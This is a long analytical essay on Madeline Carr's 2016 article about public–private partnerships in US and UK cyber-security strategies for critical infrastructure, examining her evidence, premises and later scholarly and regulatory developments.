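# Madeline Carr on public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies

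## What the article studied and how

Madeline Carr's *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (2016) is an article in *International Affairs*, a British journal of international relations. Carr asked how governments and companies in the United States and the United Kingdom each see their role in protecting vital services from cyber-attacks. She argued that the two sides expect different things of each other, which leaves it unclear who must secure privately owned infrastructure and who is accountable when security fails. She called the partnership described in official documents deeply flawed and doubted that it would last or succeed unless governments faced its problems, though she did not claim that no partnership could work.

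Carr is now Professor of Global Politics and Cybersecurity at University College London and a deputy director of the research centre REPHRAIN. She studies the implications of emerging technology for security, international order and global governance, according to her staff page there (REPHRAIN, *Madeline Carr*, 2023). She and the computer scientist Tom Crick had already made much of the article's argument in *The Problem of the P3* (short for public–private partnership), a conference paper presented in Coventry in February 2015 (Carr and Crick, 2015).

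A US statute of 2001, still in force, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include power, water, finance and transport. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea to American and British bombing theorists between the world wars, who hoped to win wars more easily by destroying an enemy's industrial base. The US government counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including dams and chemicals. The UK had nine when Carr wrote.

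A national cyber-security strategy sets out how a government plans to protect its networks and the services that depend on them. The White House published American plans under Bill Clinton in 2000 and George W. Bush in 2003, and the British government issued strategies in 2009 and 2011. All four rely on cooperation with business. The Cipher Brief's *Who's In Control?* counts more than 60 uses of "partner" or "partnership" in the 2003 strategy, which named the public–private partnership as its "cornerstone".

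A public–private partnership is any cooperative arrangement between government and firms, from jointly provided health services to contracts to build a bridge or host the Olympic Games. The public administration scholar Roger Wettenhall, whom Carr cites, even counts Drake's fleet against the Spanish Armada, since most of the ships were private vessels under contract to the Admiralty. The term is looser still in cyber-security, where national strategies often treat government's dealings with internet providers, firms like Google, security companies, the police and civil-rights groups as a single partnership. Carr narrows it to the relationship between government and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which bears most directly on national security. She complains that the term is vague, and RUSI's *Optimising Cyber Security Public–Private Partnerships*, from a British defence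 think tank, later makes the same complaint.

### How private firms came to run the infrastructure

Carr begins her history at the end of the Cold War, when demand for defence research fell. During his 1992 presidential campaign, Clinton wanted every dollar cut from military research to go to commercial technology until civilian research matched and then overtook the Cold War military effort. Carr relies here on the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Scott Wallsten, who say these conditions led to a new push for technology partnerships, though much of the groundwork dated from the 1980s. The new administration believed that only private firms could develop new technologies and bring them to market, and that government should help them do so.

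Federal policy was already moving the internet toward private ownership. In the mid-1980s the government funded and ran the backbone, the long-distance network that connects smaller ones, through the National Science Foundation (NSF), its agency for funding basic research. Officials saw this as temporary. A 1988 Senate bill would have the NSF withdraw once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs, and a 1990 bill directed it to support a fast national network in a way that encouraged private investment. The NSF also barred commercial traffic from the publicly funded network until private owners took over, which gave companies a reason to invest in their own networks. They did, though according to Carr they needed some pushing. Even so, people soon came to expect government to play only a small further role in a technology it had paid for.

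Over roughly the same period, many industrialised countries privatised water, electricity, communications and transport, hoping to free up capital and benefit from business methods. The new managers had more freedom to choose their control systems, and many replaced proprietary ones with generic programs known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). These raised productivity by letting staff run a plant from a central control room, which could be far away. Problems began when operators connected these systems to the internet. Many older installations had been protected by an "air gap", or physical isolation from outside networks. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how those gaps shrank as firms went online for efficiency and remote management.

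Only part of this history is about ownership. A public utility that puts its controls online also exposes itself to attack. In one of CSIS's examples, a hacking group linked to China kept access to the operational network of a small public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for nearly a year. Ownership matters to Carr's argument because it determines who decides how much to spend on security, and therefore whom the government has to persuade.

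Carr says that about 85 per cent of the infrastructure in the US was private by the start of the millennium. Her footnote refers to a June 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Science and Technology, *Agency Response to Cyberspace Policy Review* (2010), whose briefing note states the figure in the present tense and without a source. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, tried to trace the figure in *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (2021) and describes a circle of official citations. A 2011 report by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) cites a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which cites only the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. The earliest use he knows of is in a 2002 White House strategy, also without a source. He thinks the figure is a good-faith estimate, probably near the top of the plausible range.

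Other sources give different figures. McCarthy (2018), in *Privatizing Political Authority*, says over 90 per cent, citing a 2014 book by Peter Singer and Allan Friedman. CSIS says 50 to 85 per cent, depending on the sector, and the Congressional Research Service says only "much".

The answer also depends on whether one counts utilities or the people they serve. Rosenzweig's *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (2022) reports a study of water, non-nuclear energy and food by three George Washington University students he had advised. In Florida, private owners hold 77 per cent of the utilities, but the publicly owned 23 per cent serve 92 per cent of the population. Peterson's *And What It Means For Government Action / Inaction* cites similar figures for water from the same study, with public bodies serving 82 per cent of people in California and 95 per cent in Texas.

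The argument holds even without the 85 per cent figure, because it requires only that companies run enough of the systems whose failure would be a national emergency. Nobody doubts that they do in American finance and communications. But an argument about profit margins barely applies to American water supply, where the government's usual partner is another public body with no shareholders. Peterson adds that security in the water sector generally lags well behind that of the large private electricity and oil and gas companies, which is a reason not to treat private ownership as the cause of weak security in general. For the UK, Carr says that most critical infrastructure is private but gives no figure.

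### Two similar countries and some anonymous interviews

Carr's research covered the strategies of 17 countries, including Estonia, Finland, India, Japan and South Africa, but the article analyses only the US and the UK. She considers the US essential because strategies built on public–private partnership began there, and she chose the UK because its policy followed the American model. The two countries have similar security cultures and close ties in intelligence, commerce and defence, so she hoped that a close reading would reveal subtle differences. Comparing the US with China would reveal large differences, but they would have so many possible causes that it would be hard to explain them.

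Carr finds fairly few subtle differences between the American and British strategies. The American documents put more emphasis on the idea that private firms should take the lead, and the 2009 British strategy is more open about the government's wish to gather data. For most of the article, she treats the two countries as a single case.

Most of Carr's evidence comes from the national cyber-security strategies, testimony to congressional committees, GAO reports, and the scholarly literature on partnerships in other fields. She also held informal interviews over 18 months. She asked British and American officials responsible for cyber security how well the partnership protected critical infrastructure, what problems they had seen and how they would improve it. In the private sector, she spoke mainly to people working for infrastructure owners and operators and for cyber-security firms. These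 people were reluctant to be named, so she anonymised the interviews. She says the interviews enhance her findings rather than drive them. Six footnotes cite the interviews, but she does not say how many she held.

The conference paper supports her on this. Carr and Crick worked from secondary sources, had yet to complete a round of interviews, and called their conclusions preliminary. The 2016 article's conclusions are close to those of the 2015 paper, in places word for word. Four of the article's six interview footnotes support points already made in the paper, such as that a company cannot always tell at once whether it faces a technical fault or a serious attack. The other two support new claims that people share information most readily with colleagues they know well and that private firms are less accountable than a public body would be for the same service. A reader who distrusts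 anonymous testimony can therefore ignore the interviews and lose little. But the interviews also did little to test the argument, since nobody outside the project can tell how many people disagreed with it.

Carr sometimes relies on second-hand accounts of the private sector's views. She supports the claim that industry wants government to handle hostile states, terrorists and organised crime by quoting a written answer to Congress from a 2005 hearing. Its author, Sam Varnado, worked at Sandia, a government laboratory, and was reporting what companies thought.

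This kind of evidence can show what governments wrote, how little they defined, and where official language differs from what firms say they will do. It cannot show whether the partnership leaves power stations more or less safe than another arrangement would, because the article does not measure security outcomes and both countries it studies rely on private owners. It therefore cannot test Carr's suggestion, near the end, that states with more control over their infrastructure potentially have a significant advantage, and that a market-led approach may prove less effective than a state-led one. She presents this as a possibility and asks for the same study in China, where ownership and the relations between state and business are very different, while admitting that less open states are harder to examine in the same detail. Carr and Crick had made the same suggestion with a warning that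 such control could have profound consequences for civil liberties, with monitoring, data retention and encryption all at issue, but the 2016 conclusion omits that warning.

### Security for whom, from what, and by what means?

Before examining the partners, Carr asks three standard questions from security studies about the strategies. One is whose security they refer to. Broadly, it is the state's, but the documents break the state down into individuals, businesses and the internet itself, and she thinks these three are not easily reconciled.

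The strategies mostly assume that what is good for the state is good for individual citizens, though they include some statements of principle about privacy. That assumption looked weaker after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed large American and British programmes for collecting personal data. For some people, the state had become the threat. Governments also had strong economic reasons to protect businesses (8 per cent of GDP was online, according to one British review), but companies that receive protection might be expected to pay more of the bill. Carr asks whether national cyber security is a business subsidy if they do not.

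The internet is the oddest of the three because it is something to defend, the place attacks come from and the means of stopping them. Barack Obama's 2010 security strategy called it a "strategic national asset". Carr expects these goals to conflict in practice. Her case is strongest for individuals, where she cites an actual conflict, and weaker for the network, where she predicts conflict without giving an example. A strategy can have several beneficiaries and still be coherent if it has a way to choose between them, but she quotes nothing from either government that would settle such a choice.

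The documents list criminals, terrorists and hostile states as threats. Carr objects that these categories come from offline settings, where investigators can usually identify an attacker and work out a motive. Online, attackers can hide their location, so a company may not know which of the three it is dealing with. Both governments are most concerned about damage to the economy and an attack on critical infrastructure, a fear that grew after the cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 and the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010.

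Both governments promise that their methods will respect national values such as privacy and civil liberties. In practice, they rely mostly on industry self-regulation, best practice and, above all, information sharing, in which government and firms exchange reports on threats, weaknesses and attacks.

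## Why responsibility and accountability are unclear

Carr traces the weakness of these methods to a disagreement between government and industry about whose job it is to secure privately owned infrastructure. She does not number her steps, but her argument comes down to four premises:

1. Government treats national cyber security as a public good, a benefit that people cannot easily be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce.
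2. Owners treat it as a cost that avoided losses have to justify, and they expect the state to deal with organised crime, terrorists and hostile states.
3. Government disclaims the authority and the ability to secure private networks, while firms refuse liability for national security.
4. A partnership works only if the partners share interests or follow rules, and this one has too little of either.

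Responsibility, accountability and liability are different things. If a power company skips a precaution and a city loses electricity, responsibility concerns who had the duty to take the precaution, accountability concerns who can make the company answer for its failure and impose consequences, and liability concerns who must pay the shops and households that lost money. Carr often writes "responsibility or liability", but a law can settle one without the other. A regulator may be able to fine a company that owes its customers no compensation, and a court may award damages where no rule specified what the company had to do.

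### A public good for one side, a cost for the other

Carr infers the first premise from the strategies' cooperative language. The British government, for example, wrote that everyone benefits from cyberspace and so "we all have a responsibility to help protect it".

Strictly speaking, much of cyber security is not a public good. A power company that protects its control room gets part of the benefit itself and can keep its rivals from sharing that part. The rest is what economists call a spillover, a benefit to everyone who depends on the power staying on. Carr and Crick define a public good more loosely, as something that benefits the community at large, and the 2016 article seems to use the term the same way. The looser definition does little harm to the argument, because markets also supply too little of anything with large spillovers. A bigger problem is that governments usually pay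 for public goods, such as armies, or force others to provide them. The strategies mostly do neither, so the premise that cyber security is a public good reflects officials' writing more accurately than their actions.

Carr says that private owners accept responsibility for their systems up to the point where preventing an outage would cost them more than dealing with it. They object to doing more because security good enough to protect the nation would be expensive, and because they do not want to accept liability for their products or systems in a society as litigious as America's.

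Carr supports this by applying an economic argument from Stiglitz and Wallsten's *Public-Private Technology Partnerships* to cyber security. They argue that profit-maximising firms invest less in research and development than would be best for society, mainly because the knowledge spills over to others. The same reasoning applies to security, but the empirical studies Stiglitz and Wallsten mention concern research spending, so they cannot show how much firms underspend on security.

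An invented example, not Carr's, shows how far an operator's interest in security can fall short of society's. A security measure costs £2m a year and cuts the yearly chance of an outage from 5 to 1 per cent. An outage costs the operator £10m and society £200m in all, including the operator's loss. The measure would save the operator an average of £0.4m a year (4 per cent of £10m), which is less than it costs, so the operator declines it. Society would gain an average of £8m a year (4 per cent of £200m), four times the cost.

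The two sides would still agree about many measures. If this one cost £0.3m a year, the operator would buy it without prompting, and at £9m neither side would think it worth buying. They disagree only when the price is between £0.4m and £8m. Carr therefore overstates the conflict when she calls the owners' business model "largely incompatible" with promoting a public good.

Government could change the operator's decision by paying it £1.6m a year, by requiring the measure, or by making it liable for enough of the damage that each outage cost it £50m. Information sharing would change the decision only if the operator learned that the measure cut the yearly chance of an outage by 20 percentage points, five times its earlier estimate, which seems unlikely.

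Owners also divide responsibility by type of attacker. According to the testimony Carr cites, they would deal with background noise, individual hackers and possibly hacktivists, and leave the rest to the state. This division is hard to apply when the attacker is unknown, as in Carr's example of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Most security specialists suspected an insider, but attention then shifted to North Korea, whose leader is assassinated in a Sony film. On the industry's view, responsibility for stopping the attack would have passed from Sony to the US government when the suspect changed, which was after the damage had been done.

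### Who disclaims what

Carr's evidence for government's reluctance is mostly American and dates from 2000 to 2003. Michael Vatis of the FBI told Congress in 2000 that government had "neither the responsibility nor the expertise" to act as the private sector's system administrator. The Bush administration went further in its 2003 strategy, stating that the federal government could not and should not secure the networks of private banks, energy companies and transport firms. The claims about ability and authority are separate, because a government can hire people if it lacks the ability but needs a new law if it lacks the authority.

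By the time Carr wrote, Congress and federal regulators had already claimed that authority in several sectors. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2013) lists mandatory federal cyber-security standards for banks, health care, nuclear plants and the bulk power system, which includes the electricity transmission network and some generation. The electricity regulator had approved eight such standards, covering matters from staff training to recovery plans. Information technology, communications, water, and oil and gas had no direct federal cyber-security regulation. Carr cites a passage on the page after this list but does not mention the rules.

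The third premise is therefore too broad a description of American policy, though it fits the sectors without rules. In the invented example, an operator in one of those sectors has no federal duty to buy the £2m measure and no federal regulator to punish it for declining. Other people bear £190m of the loss unless a court makes the operator pay. Some liability exists even in those sectors. Officials who coordinate the oil and gas sector told GAO that legal repercussions over standards of care might lead companies to follow security guidance. In a regulated sector, the operator has a duty and answers to a regulator, but it may still be unclear who compensates the public.

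### What a partnership needs

For the last premise, Carr uses research on partnerships in other fields. Wettenhall distinguishes horizontal partnerships, in which the partners decide by consensus, from hierarchical ones, in which one party has control. He implies that only horizontal partnerships are true partnerships. Carr notes that the strategies avoid any hint of hierarchy and assume a common challenge, although government and the private sector see it differently.

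Stephen Linder identifies six uses of the term "partnership", and Carr borrows two. Under "management reform", officials are supposed to learn from their business partners and become more entrepreneurial. American officials agreed that business is more flexible and innovative, but Carr says they rejected the idea that government should change. Instead, they used this belief to argue that firms should take the lead. Under "power sharing", trust replaces adversarial regulation, each partner brings something the other values, and the partners share responsibility, knowledge or risk. Carr thinks the cyber-security partnership fits this only partly, because both sides want to share knowledge but disagree about responsibility.

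In her introduction to a 1999 journal issue on partnerships, Pauline Vaillancourt Rosenau wrote that they are more likely to succeed if the partners make key decisions at the start and put them in a concrete plan, draw clear lines of responsibility, set achievable goals, create incentives and monitor progress. She also denied that partnerships necessarily reduce regulation. Government still has to monitor and regulate where profit may conflict with the care of vulnerable people, as in homes for the elderly.

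Carr is concerned that partnerships weaken democratic accountability, because they often give private firms decisions that elected officials would normally make. Voters cannot remove a utility's board the way they can remove a minister who neglects the power grid. If accountability passes to the firm along with the task, political leaders no longer have to answer for the result.

American strategy did badly on this checklist. GAO found that it included few milestones or performance measures, did not fully account for costs, and assigned high-level roles but left important details unclear. This supports Carr, but most of GAO's examples of unclear roles involve overlap or conflict between federal agencies. For instance, several Defense Department offices had overlapping duties for domestic cyber incidents, and two agencies issued different reporting instructions. These examples provide little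 evidence about Carr's concern, which is how responsibility is divided between government and firms.

The claim that a partnership needs either shared interests or rules is less secure. Carr says that in the late 1990s, when much of this literature appeared, there was little evidence on how often partnerships succeeded. She also notes that a financial arrangement can hold partners together, as the £1.6m payment would in the invented example, but her conclusion leaves out payment. Interests can also change. CSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection* says that a sense of urgency can bond the two sides and that partnerships go through weak and strong periods. Carr says the cyber-security partnership lacks interests and rules "in sufficient quantity" but does not say how much would be enough.

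### Where information sharing gets stuck

In 2015, Carr and Crick thought that the usual reasons for forming a partnership, mutual need or payment, were easiest to see in information sharing. A year later, Carr wrote that neither reason fully explained information sharing. Tracing a report from a company to the government and then to other companies helps show why.

The process starts when a company notices a problem, which may or may not be an attack, and has to decide whether to tell anyone. Staying quiet may give it an advantage if it can fix a weakness before its competitors hear of it. Security firms have a stronger reason to stay quiet, because they sell this kind of information and the government might pass it to their rivals. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2010) reports that some companies also feared public disclosure and a loss of market share.

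US-CERT, the federal warning centre, put its alerts through a strict review because companies expected them to be accurate. Removing classified or law-enforcement material could add days, but one private-sector official told GAO that companies expected a response within minutes. Officials also had to treat companies alike, which made it hard to give specific details to the firms under attack.

Classified information adds to the problem because officials can share it only with people who have security clearance, and even those people often cannot act on it without exposing it. Granting more clearances might help less than companies hoped. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that classified material is mostly about who is attacking, whereas a company protecting its network needs to know what is happening and how. One private-sector official preferred unclassified warnings that companies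 could pass on.

Carr's interviews suggested that personal ties get around some of these obstacles. GAO had found much the same in 2001, when every organisation it studied called trust essential and said it grew mainly through personal relationships. Energy Department officials said in 2010 that long-standing relationships made them willing to share sensitive information with energy companies. But Carr notes that staff turnover is fairly high in both network security and the public service, so these ties are easily lost. They also do little for accountability, because nobody has a duty to warn a friend at another company and an outsider would struggle to find out whether anyone did.

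Formal schemes had made some progress too. In a pilot that began in December 2009, the US government shared 494 reports and other products with the financial sector's information-sharing centre by mid-2010 and received 135 in return. Homeland Security officials said these included sensitive information the two sides had not shared before. Carr and Crick also describe a scheme that the British government and industry launched jointly in 2013. The 2016 article leaves it out.

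### Is the partnership "dysfunctional"?

Carr's main evidence on performance is the 2010 GAO study. GAO interviewed five government councils, each made up of agencies concerned with one sector, on ten services they might expect from firms. Four of the councils said that firms in their sector were committed to carrying out plans and recommendations to a "great" or "moderate" extent. The fifth, for IT, reported that level of commitment on only one service, technical expertise. Carr finds this especially worrying because the other sectors depend on IT.

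These scores make some sectors look worse than they were, because the councils did not expect every service to a great or moderate extent. The right-hand column below compares the services each council said it received with those it said it expected, leaving out the two "don't know" answers.

| Sector | Services provided to a great or moderate extent | Services that met the council's expectations |
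| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking and finance | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Communications | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Defence industry | 6 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Energy | 5 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
| IT | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The IT sector still does very badly, but firms in the other four sectors gave government most of what it expected. A lack of direct federal cyber-security regulation does not explain the difference either, because neither IT nor communications had any and their results were very different.

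Government did worse. GAO also surveyed 56 people from the private side of the five sectors, and 98 per cent expected timely and useful threat information to a great or moderate extent, but only 27 per cent said they were getting it. Carr does not give these figures. They support her view that the partnership was failing, but they fit her explanation less well, since slow reviews and security clearances have little to do with shareholders or profit margins.

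The ratings measure how satisfied each side was with the other, not security itself. The leaders of industry bodies chose whom to invite to the survey, and GAO warned that the results do not generalise beyond the people it consulted. GAO's verdict was also milder than Carr's. It found that both sides saw value in the partnership, which would remain "less than optimal" without improvement.

Carr also draws on the 2013 study, in which many experts said that companies had not done enough to protect critical infrastructure. She adds that the private sector blamed government for failing to make a convincing business case for more spending. According to GAO, it was the experts who gave that explanation, and they also faulted government for not doing enough to engage companies. If the experts were right, better persuasion might solve much of the problem. But it often won't if Carr is right about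 incentives, because an honest business case would show that buying isn't worthwhile for the operator in the invented example.

Private firms may be less accountable than public bodies, as Carr argues, but public accountability did not guarantee good security. In the same report, only 8 of 22 major federal agencies said they complied with the legal requirements for managing cyber risk, down from 13 of 24 a year earlier.

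Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure regulators need to improve cyber metrics* (2015) reports that a later GAO study found agencies and infrastructure providers working together more closely. Eleven of the 15 sectors the study examined faced significant cyber risks, but only a few had ways to measure the threat and track efforts to reduce it. "Dysfunctional" is too strong a word for the working relationship, since the two sides did cooperate in several sectors. It is fairer as a criticism of the partnership's design, because after 15 years the government still had no consistent way to tell whether security was improving.

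### Self-regulating networks and Carr's own advice

The security scholars Dunn-Cavelty and Suter (2009), in *Public–Private Partnerships are no silver bullet*, accept that these partnerships have problems but consider cooperation between state and industry inevitable. They propose relying more on networks of firms that organise and regulate themselves. Government would coordinate these networks and look for ways to motivate them to protect infrastructure, instead of directing and monitoring them.

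Carr accepts that this "may provide some forward momentum" but objects on grounds of accountability. If firms regulate themselves and government only coordinates, it is hard to say which elected official answers for a failure. Dunn-Cavelty and Suter were aware of this danger, and Carr quotes them as calling it "extremely delicate" for government to pass responsibility for security to the private sector. Her objection does not rule out their proposal, since a minister could still answer to parliament for how well the networks performed. But the minister would need to know how they were performing, which is difficult without the monitoring that Dunn-Cavelty and Suter want government to give up. Cost is also a problem. A network might get a power company to consider the banks it supplies, but households would not be members, and nobody in the network would have a commercial reason to pay for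 protecting them.

Carr's recommendations are modest. She first recommends openly admitting the partnership's weaknesses so that work on fixing them can begin, and she calls this the article's core contribution. She also suggests calling it a "relationship" instead of a partnership. This would avoid misleadingly implying a shared purpose, but it would not give anyone a new duty.

Her third suggestion is to replace the national cyber-security strategy with a national cyber-resilience strategy. She does not develop the idea, but resilience usually means keeping services running during an attack or restoring them quickly. That may be a more realistic goal than preventing every attack, but it does not settle who should pay. In the invented example, if the chance of an outage stayed at 5 per cent, a recovery plan that halved the damage would be worth £5m a year to society but only £0.25m to the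 operator.

Carr's last recommendation is to study countries with public ownership or more state control. She does not say that Britain or the US should copy them, or that regulation is necessarily the answer. This caution is in tension with an earlier passage, where she writes that market incentives cannot produce the level of security a nation needs and that "oversight and some level of regulation are necessary". She does not say which rules she has in mind or who should enforce them.

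## Scholarly replies and the policy record since 2016

Several later scholars agree with Carr that it is unclear who must do what in cyber security. They disagree with her about what firms want, how firms came to provide security and whom that security is for. McCarthy, an international relations scholar, responds to the article directly, quoting it on accountability and disputing what it says about outsourcing, though elsewhere he cites it only for background. Other studies start from Danish practice, American law on privatisation or the record of individual US sectors, so they are better read as tests of Carr's premises than as reviews of her article.

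### Loyalty and disagreement

Carr assumes that owners protect their systems only as far as it pays. Christensen and Petersen (2017), in *Public–private partnerships on cyber security*, studied Danish practice and concluded that firms also act from loyalty and commitment. They also think a partnership does not need an agreed purpose. In Denmark, the partners disagreed about what was under threat, how far the problem extended and whose expertise counted. Christensen and Petersen see these disagreements as a possible source of new ideas and call the result "partnering through dissent".

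If they are right, Carr's fourth premise is too strict, because partners can work together without sharing a view of the problem. An engineer who suspects a faulty valve and an intelligence officer who suspects a foreign government may each notice something the other misses. But the Danish disagreements concern the nature of the threat, while Carr is mainly worried about who pays and who is accountable for failure. Partners can cooperate for years while disagreeing about a threat, but a backup control room may never get built if they disagree about who should pay for it.

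Loyalty might persuade a firm to pay. In the invented example, the £2m measure would leave the operator £1.6m a year worse off, so its board would have to think loyalty was worth that much every year. Some boards might, but it is less obvious which country a multinational should be loyal to. EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, belongs to the French state. Loyalty also does little for accountability, because no regulator can fine a company for lacking it.

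In a *Cyber Security* brief for companies, Christensen and Petersen (2017) support Carr on the basic problem, describing "a great deal of confusion" about who should do what and when. They add that firms often have little interest in paying for a full investigation of an attack, because they care more about their own weaknesses and the effect on their business than about who did it. This makes it even harder to divide responsibility by type of attacker, because a company may expect the state to deal with hostile governments but have no reason to find out whether one was involved.

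Even so, the brief recommends voluntary effort and self-regulation, because its authors think uncertainty about attackers makes governing through legislation very difficult. This is close to Dunn-Cavelty and Suter's proposal, and Carr's objection about accountability applies to both. The brief does suggest one form of pressure, which is for companies to report on cyber security as they already do on social responsibility. Critics dismiss social responsibility reports as public relations, but Christensen and Petersen think they force firms to defend their actions morally. Similar reports on cyber security would help the public judge firms, but would not give anyone the power to punish a firm that did badly.

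### Did governments outsource security?

Eichensehr's *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Texas Law Review, 2017) contrasts American cyber security with ordinary privatisation, in which a government decides that a firm could do one of the government's tasks and signs a contract. In cyber security, firms often chose their own roles and worked without a contract. Microsoft, for example, went to court for permission to seize control of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control, partly on the grounds of trademark infringement. In 2014 a coalition of technology companies sent information about a hacking group, which they linked to Chinese intelligence, to 64 trusted firms in 22 countries. The firms removed more than 43,000 installations of malware associated with the group, without help from law enforcement.

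These cases count against Carr's claim that firms avoid responsibility for national security, because some firms evidently seek it out. They have commercial reasons to do so. Eichensehr notes that publicly accusing a foreign government of hacking is excellent advertising for a security company. But most of her examples involve software and security companies, while Carr was writing about owners of infrastructure, such as water companies, which would attract few customers by making such accusations.

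Banks are an exception because they are critical infrastructure with strong defences of their own. When the FBI showed a group of banks the cases it was tracking, the banks were already following all but one. Banks also resisted when Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, sought access to their networks. So government does not always disclaim responsibility for defending private networks. Eichensehr finds cases in which companies wanted government to do more and it refused, and others in which government wanted to do more and companies refused.

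McCarthy uses Eichensehr's work to argue that worries about outsourcing are largely misplaced, because states are not contracting out their security functions. This is a fair criticism of the word "outsourcing", at least in the United States, where private companies already owned most of the electricity industry. It is weaker for Britain, where ministers oversaw publicly owned electricity and water industries until the privatisations Carr describes, so private owners did take over some duties from the state. However, the state had not previously defended those systems against attacks over the internet, because few of them were online.

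Carr's concern about accountability applies however a firm got its role, because voters have no say over its board. The lack of a contract may even make the problem worse, because governments can use contracts to require training, inspections and minimum standards. Eichensehr thinks private firms currently support public values in many ways, but she calls this "a present fortuity", meaning it could change if their interests did.

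She also warns that government can be the source of the problem. US agencies have bought knowledge of software flaws and sometimes kept it from the companies that could have fixed them, leaving the software's users exposed. Giving government more of the work would make it easier to know whom to blame, but might not improve the work.

### Whose security?

McCarthy objects more broadly to how Carr and others treat security as a public good. He says they take the division between public and private for granted and assume that the state provides security for society as a whole. Carr asks how well partnerships provide national security but, in McCarthy's view, not what kind of society they protect or who gains from it.

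McCarthy thinks that state policy reflects whichever groups control the state. He contrasts the Bush administration, which saw market intervention as disruptive, with the Obama administration, which wanted a strong government role. He argues that partnerships mix public and private roles in cyber security to keep them separate elsewhere. In his view, by protecting intellectual property, partnerships help firms keep the right to decide which technologies everyone else will depend on, and they protect an economy that distributes its rewards unequally. He wants the public to help define cyber risks, much as British officials have consulted people about food standards.

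Carr has part of an answer, because she asks whose security the strategies refer to and whether firms are getting a subsidy. But she leaves a gap by not returning to these questions when she judges the partnership. The £200m social loss in the invented example adds everyone's losses together, so a recovery plan could restore power to banks first and poor households last and still look like good value by that measure.

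McCarthy's evidence is stronger on intellectual property than on power stations. He mentions the fortunes of Bill Gates and Google's founders, but the wealth of some of government's partners doesn't show that the partnership made them rich. A long power cut would also hurt people who own no shares. His objection gives a reason to ask who benefits from a rule, but somebody still needs to be responsible for keeping the power on.

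### What worked in American sectors

The best evidence on whether Carr's argument holds across sectors comes from *An Improvised Patchwork* (2021), a study of US critical infrastructure by the MIT researchers Atkins and Lawson. They used public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior private-sector managers, and found that the partnerships varied considerably in how well they worked. The main predictors of success appeared to be the kind of threat that cyber attacks posed to firms' own operations and how much regulatory pressure the firms faced.

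Both predictors support Carr's account of incentives. If an outage cost the operator in the invented example £60m instead of £10m, the £2m measure would save it an average of £2.4m a year, and it would buy the measure without prompting. Where the operator's own losses are too small, a regulator can give it a reason to buy. This evidence is more consistent with Carr's earlier statement that some regulation is necessary than with her cautious recommendations.

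But the variation between sectors counts against Carr's general verdict. If partnerships worked well in some sectors, private ownership and the profit motive cannot be enough to make them fail. In a later article, *Integration of Effort* (2022), Atkins and Lawson describe the interests of government and owners as "only partly aligned", which is more accurate than Carr's "largely incompatible". They still conclude that this partial alignment makes some kind of state action necessary.

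Atkins and Lawson also found that competition within an industry affected the results, and that government agencies did better if they had technical expertise, resources to help firms and a long relationship with the sector. These findings may help explain why the communications sector did so much better than IT in GAO's 2010 study, a difference that regulation does not explain. Trust mattered in every sector, and people often built it through personal relationships, as Carr's interviewees had suggested.

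Interviews cannot establish that regulation caused the better results. Congress may have found it easier to regulate industries that were already well organised, or regulated firms may have had more practice at dealing with officials. Atkins and Lawson's separate study of US financial services, *Cooperation amidst competition* (2021), found that considerable gaps remained despite the sector's success.

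### Britain adds rules

Carr doubted that the partnership would be durable or effective unless governments faced its problems. Her prediction is hard to test in Britain because the government did face some of them, so if the partnership lasts there, it may be because it changed.

In November 2015, before Carr's article appeared, Robert Hannigan, then director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that the free market was failing on cyber security. In its 2016 strategy, the government similarly admitted that relying on the market had not changed behaviour widely or quickly enough. In the doctoral thesis *Securitisation and the Role of the State in Delivering UK Cyber Security*, Hallows (2020) describes this strategy as a significant change of approach. The state took a more active role through a new National Cyber Security Centre, and on Hallows's figures the budget was nearly double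 that of the previous five years.

Responsibility remained unclear despite the increased activity. After the strategy came out, Collier wrote in *The UK's Alphabet Soup* that a loose network still protected British infrastructure and that its members' roles "remain ill-defined". Hallows also points to continuing attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. These attacks are weak evidence about whether the new approach worked, because nobody knows how many there would have been under the old one. WannaCry's best-known British victim was the publicly owned National Health Service, so private ownership does not explain that failure.

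The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 made a bigger difference to Carr's argument. They legally required operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to take appropriate and proportionate security measures and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators could fine operators up to £17m. The regulations put into British law a European Union directive that the European Commission had proposed in 2013, three years before Carr's article, so the policy cannot have originated with the article.

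For the services they cover, the regulations settle two of Carr's questions by making the operator responsible for security and accountable to a regulator. Whether this changes an operator's decisions depends on how the regulator uses its powers. If it fined the operator in the invented example £17m after every outage, each outage would cost the operator £27m. The £2m measure would then save it only £1.08m a year, so it would still decline. Inspections before an outage could work better. The operator saves £1.6m a year by going without the measure, so a £17m fine would make the measure worth adopting if the operator had more than about a 9 per cent chance each year of being caught without it.

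A bill now before Parliament would extend these duties. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, and UK Parliament describes it as amending the 2018 regulations. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, it would add these groups:

- data centres
- suppliers that regulators designate as critical
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT
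- large load controllers, which can remotely adjust the electricity use of many devices at once.

The additions matter because a power company can meet its own duties and still fail if the firm that runs its computers is hacked. As introduced, the bill would also require a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and let ministers give regulated organisations binding directions on national security grounds. The power to give such directions is hard to reconcile with the partnership of equals in the early strategies and, in Wettenhall's terms, makes the relationship more hierarchical.

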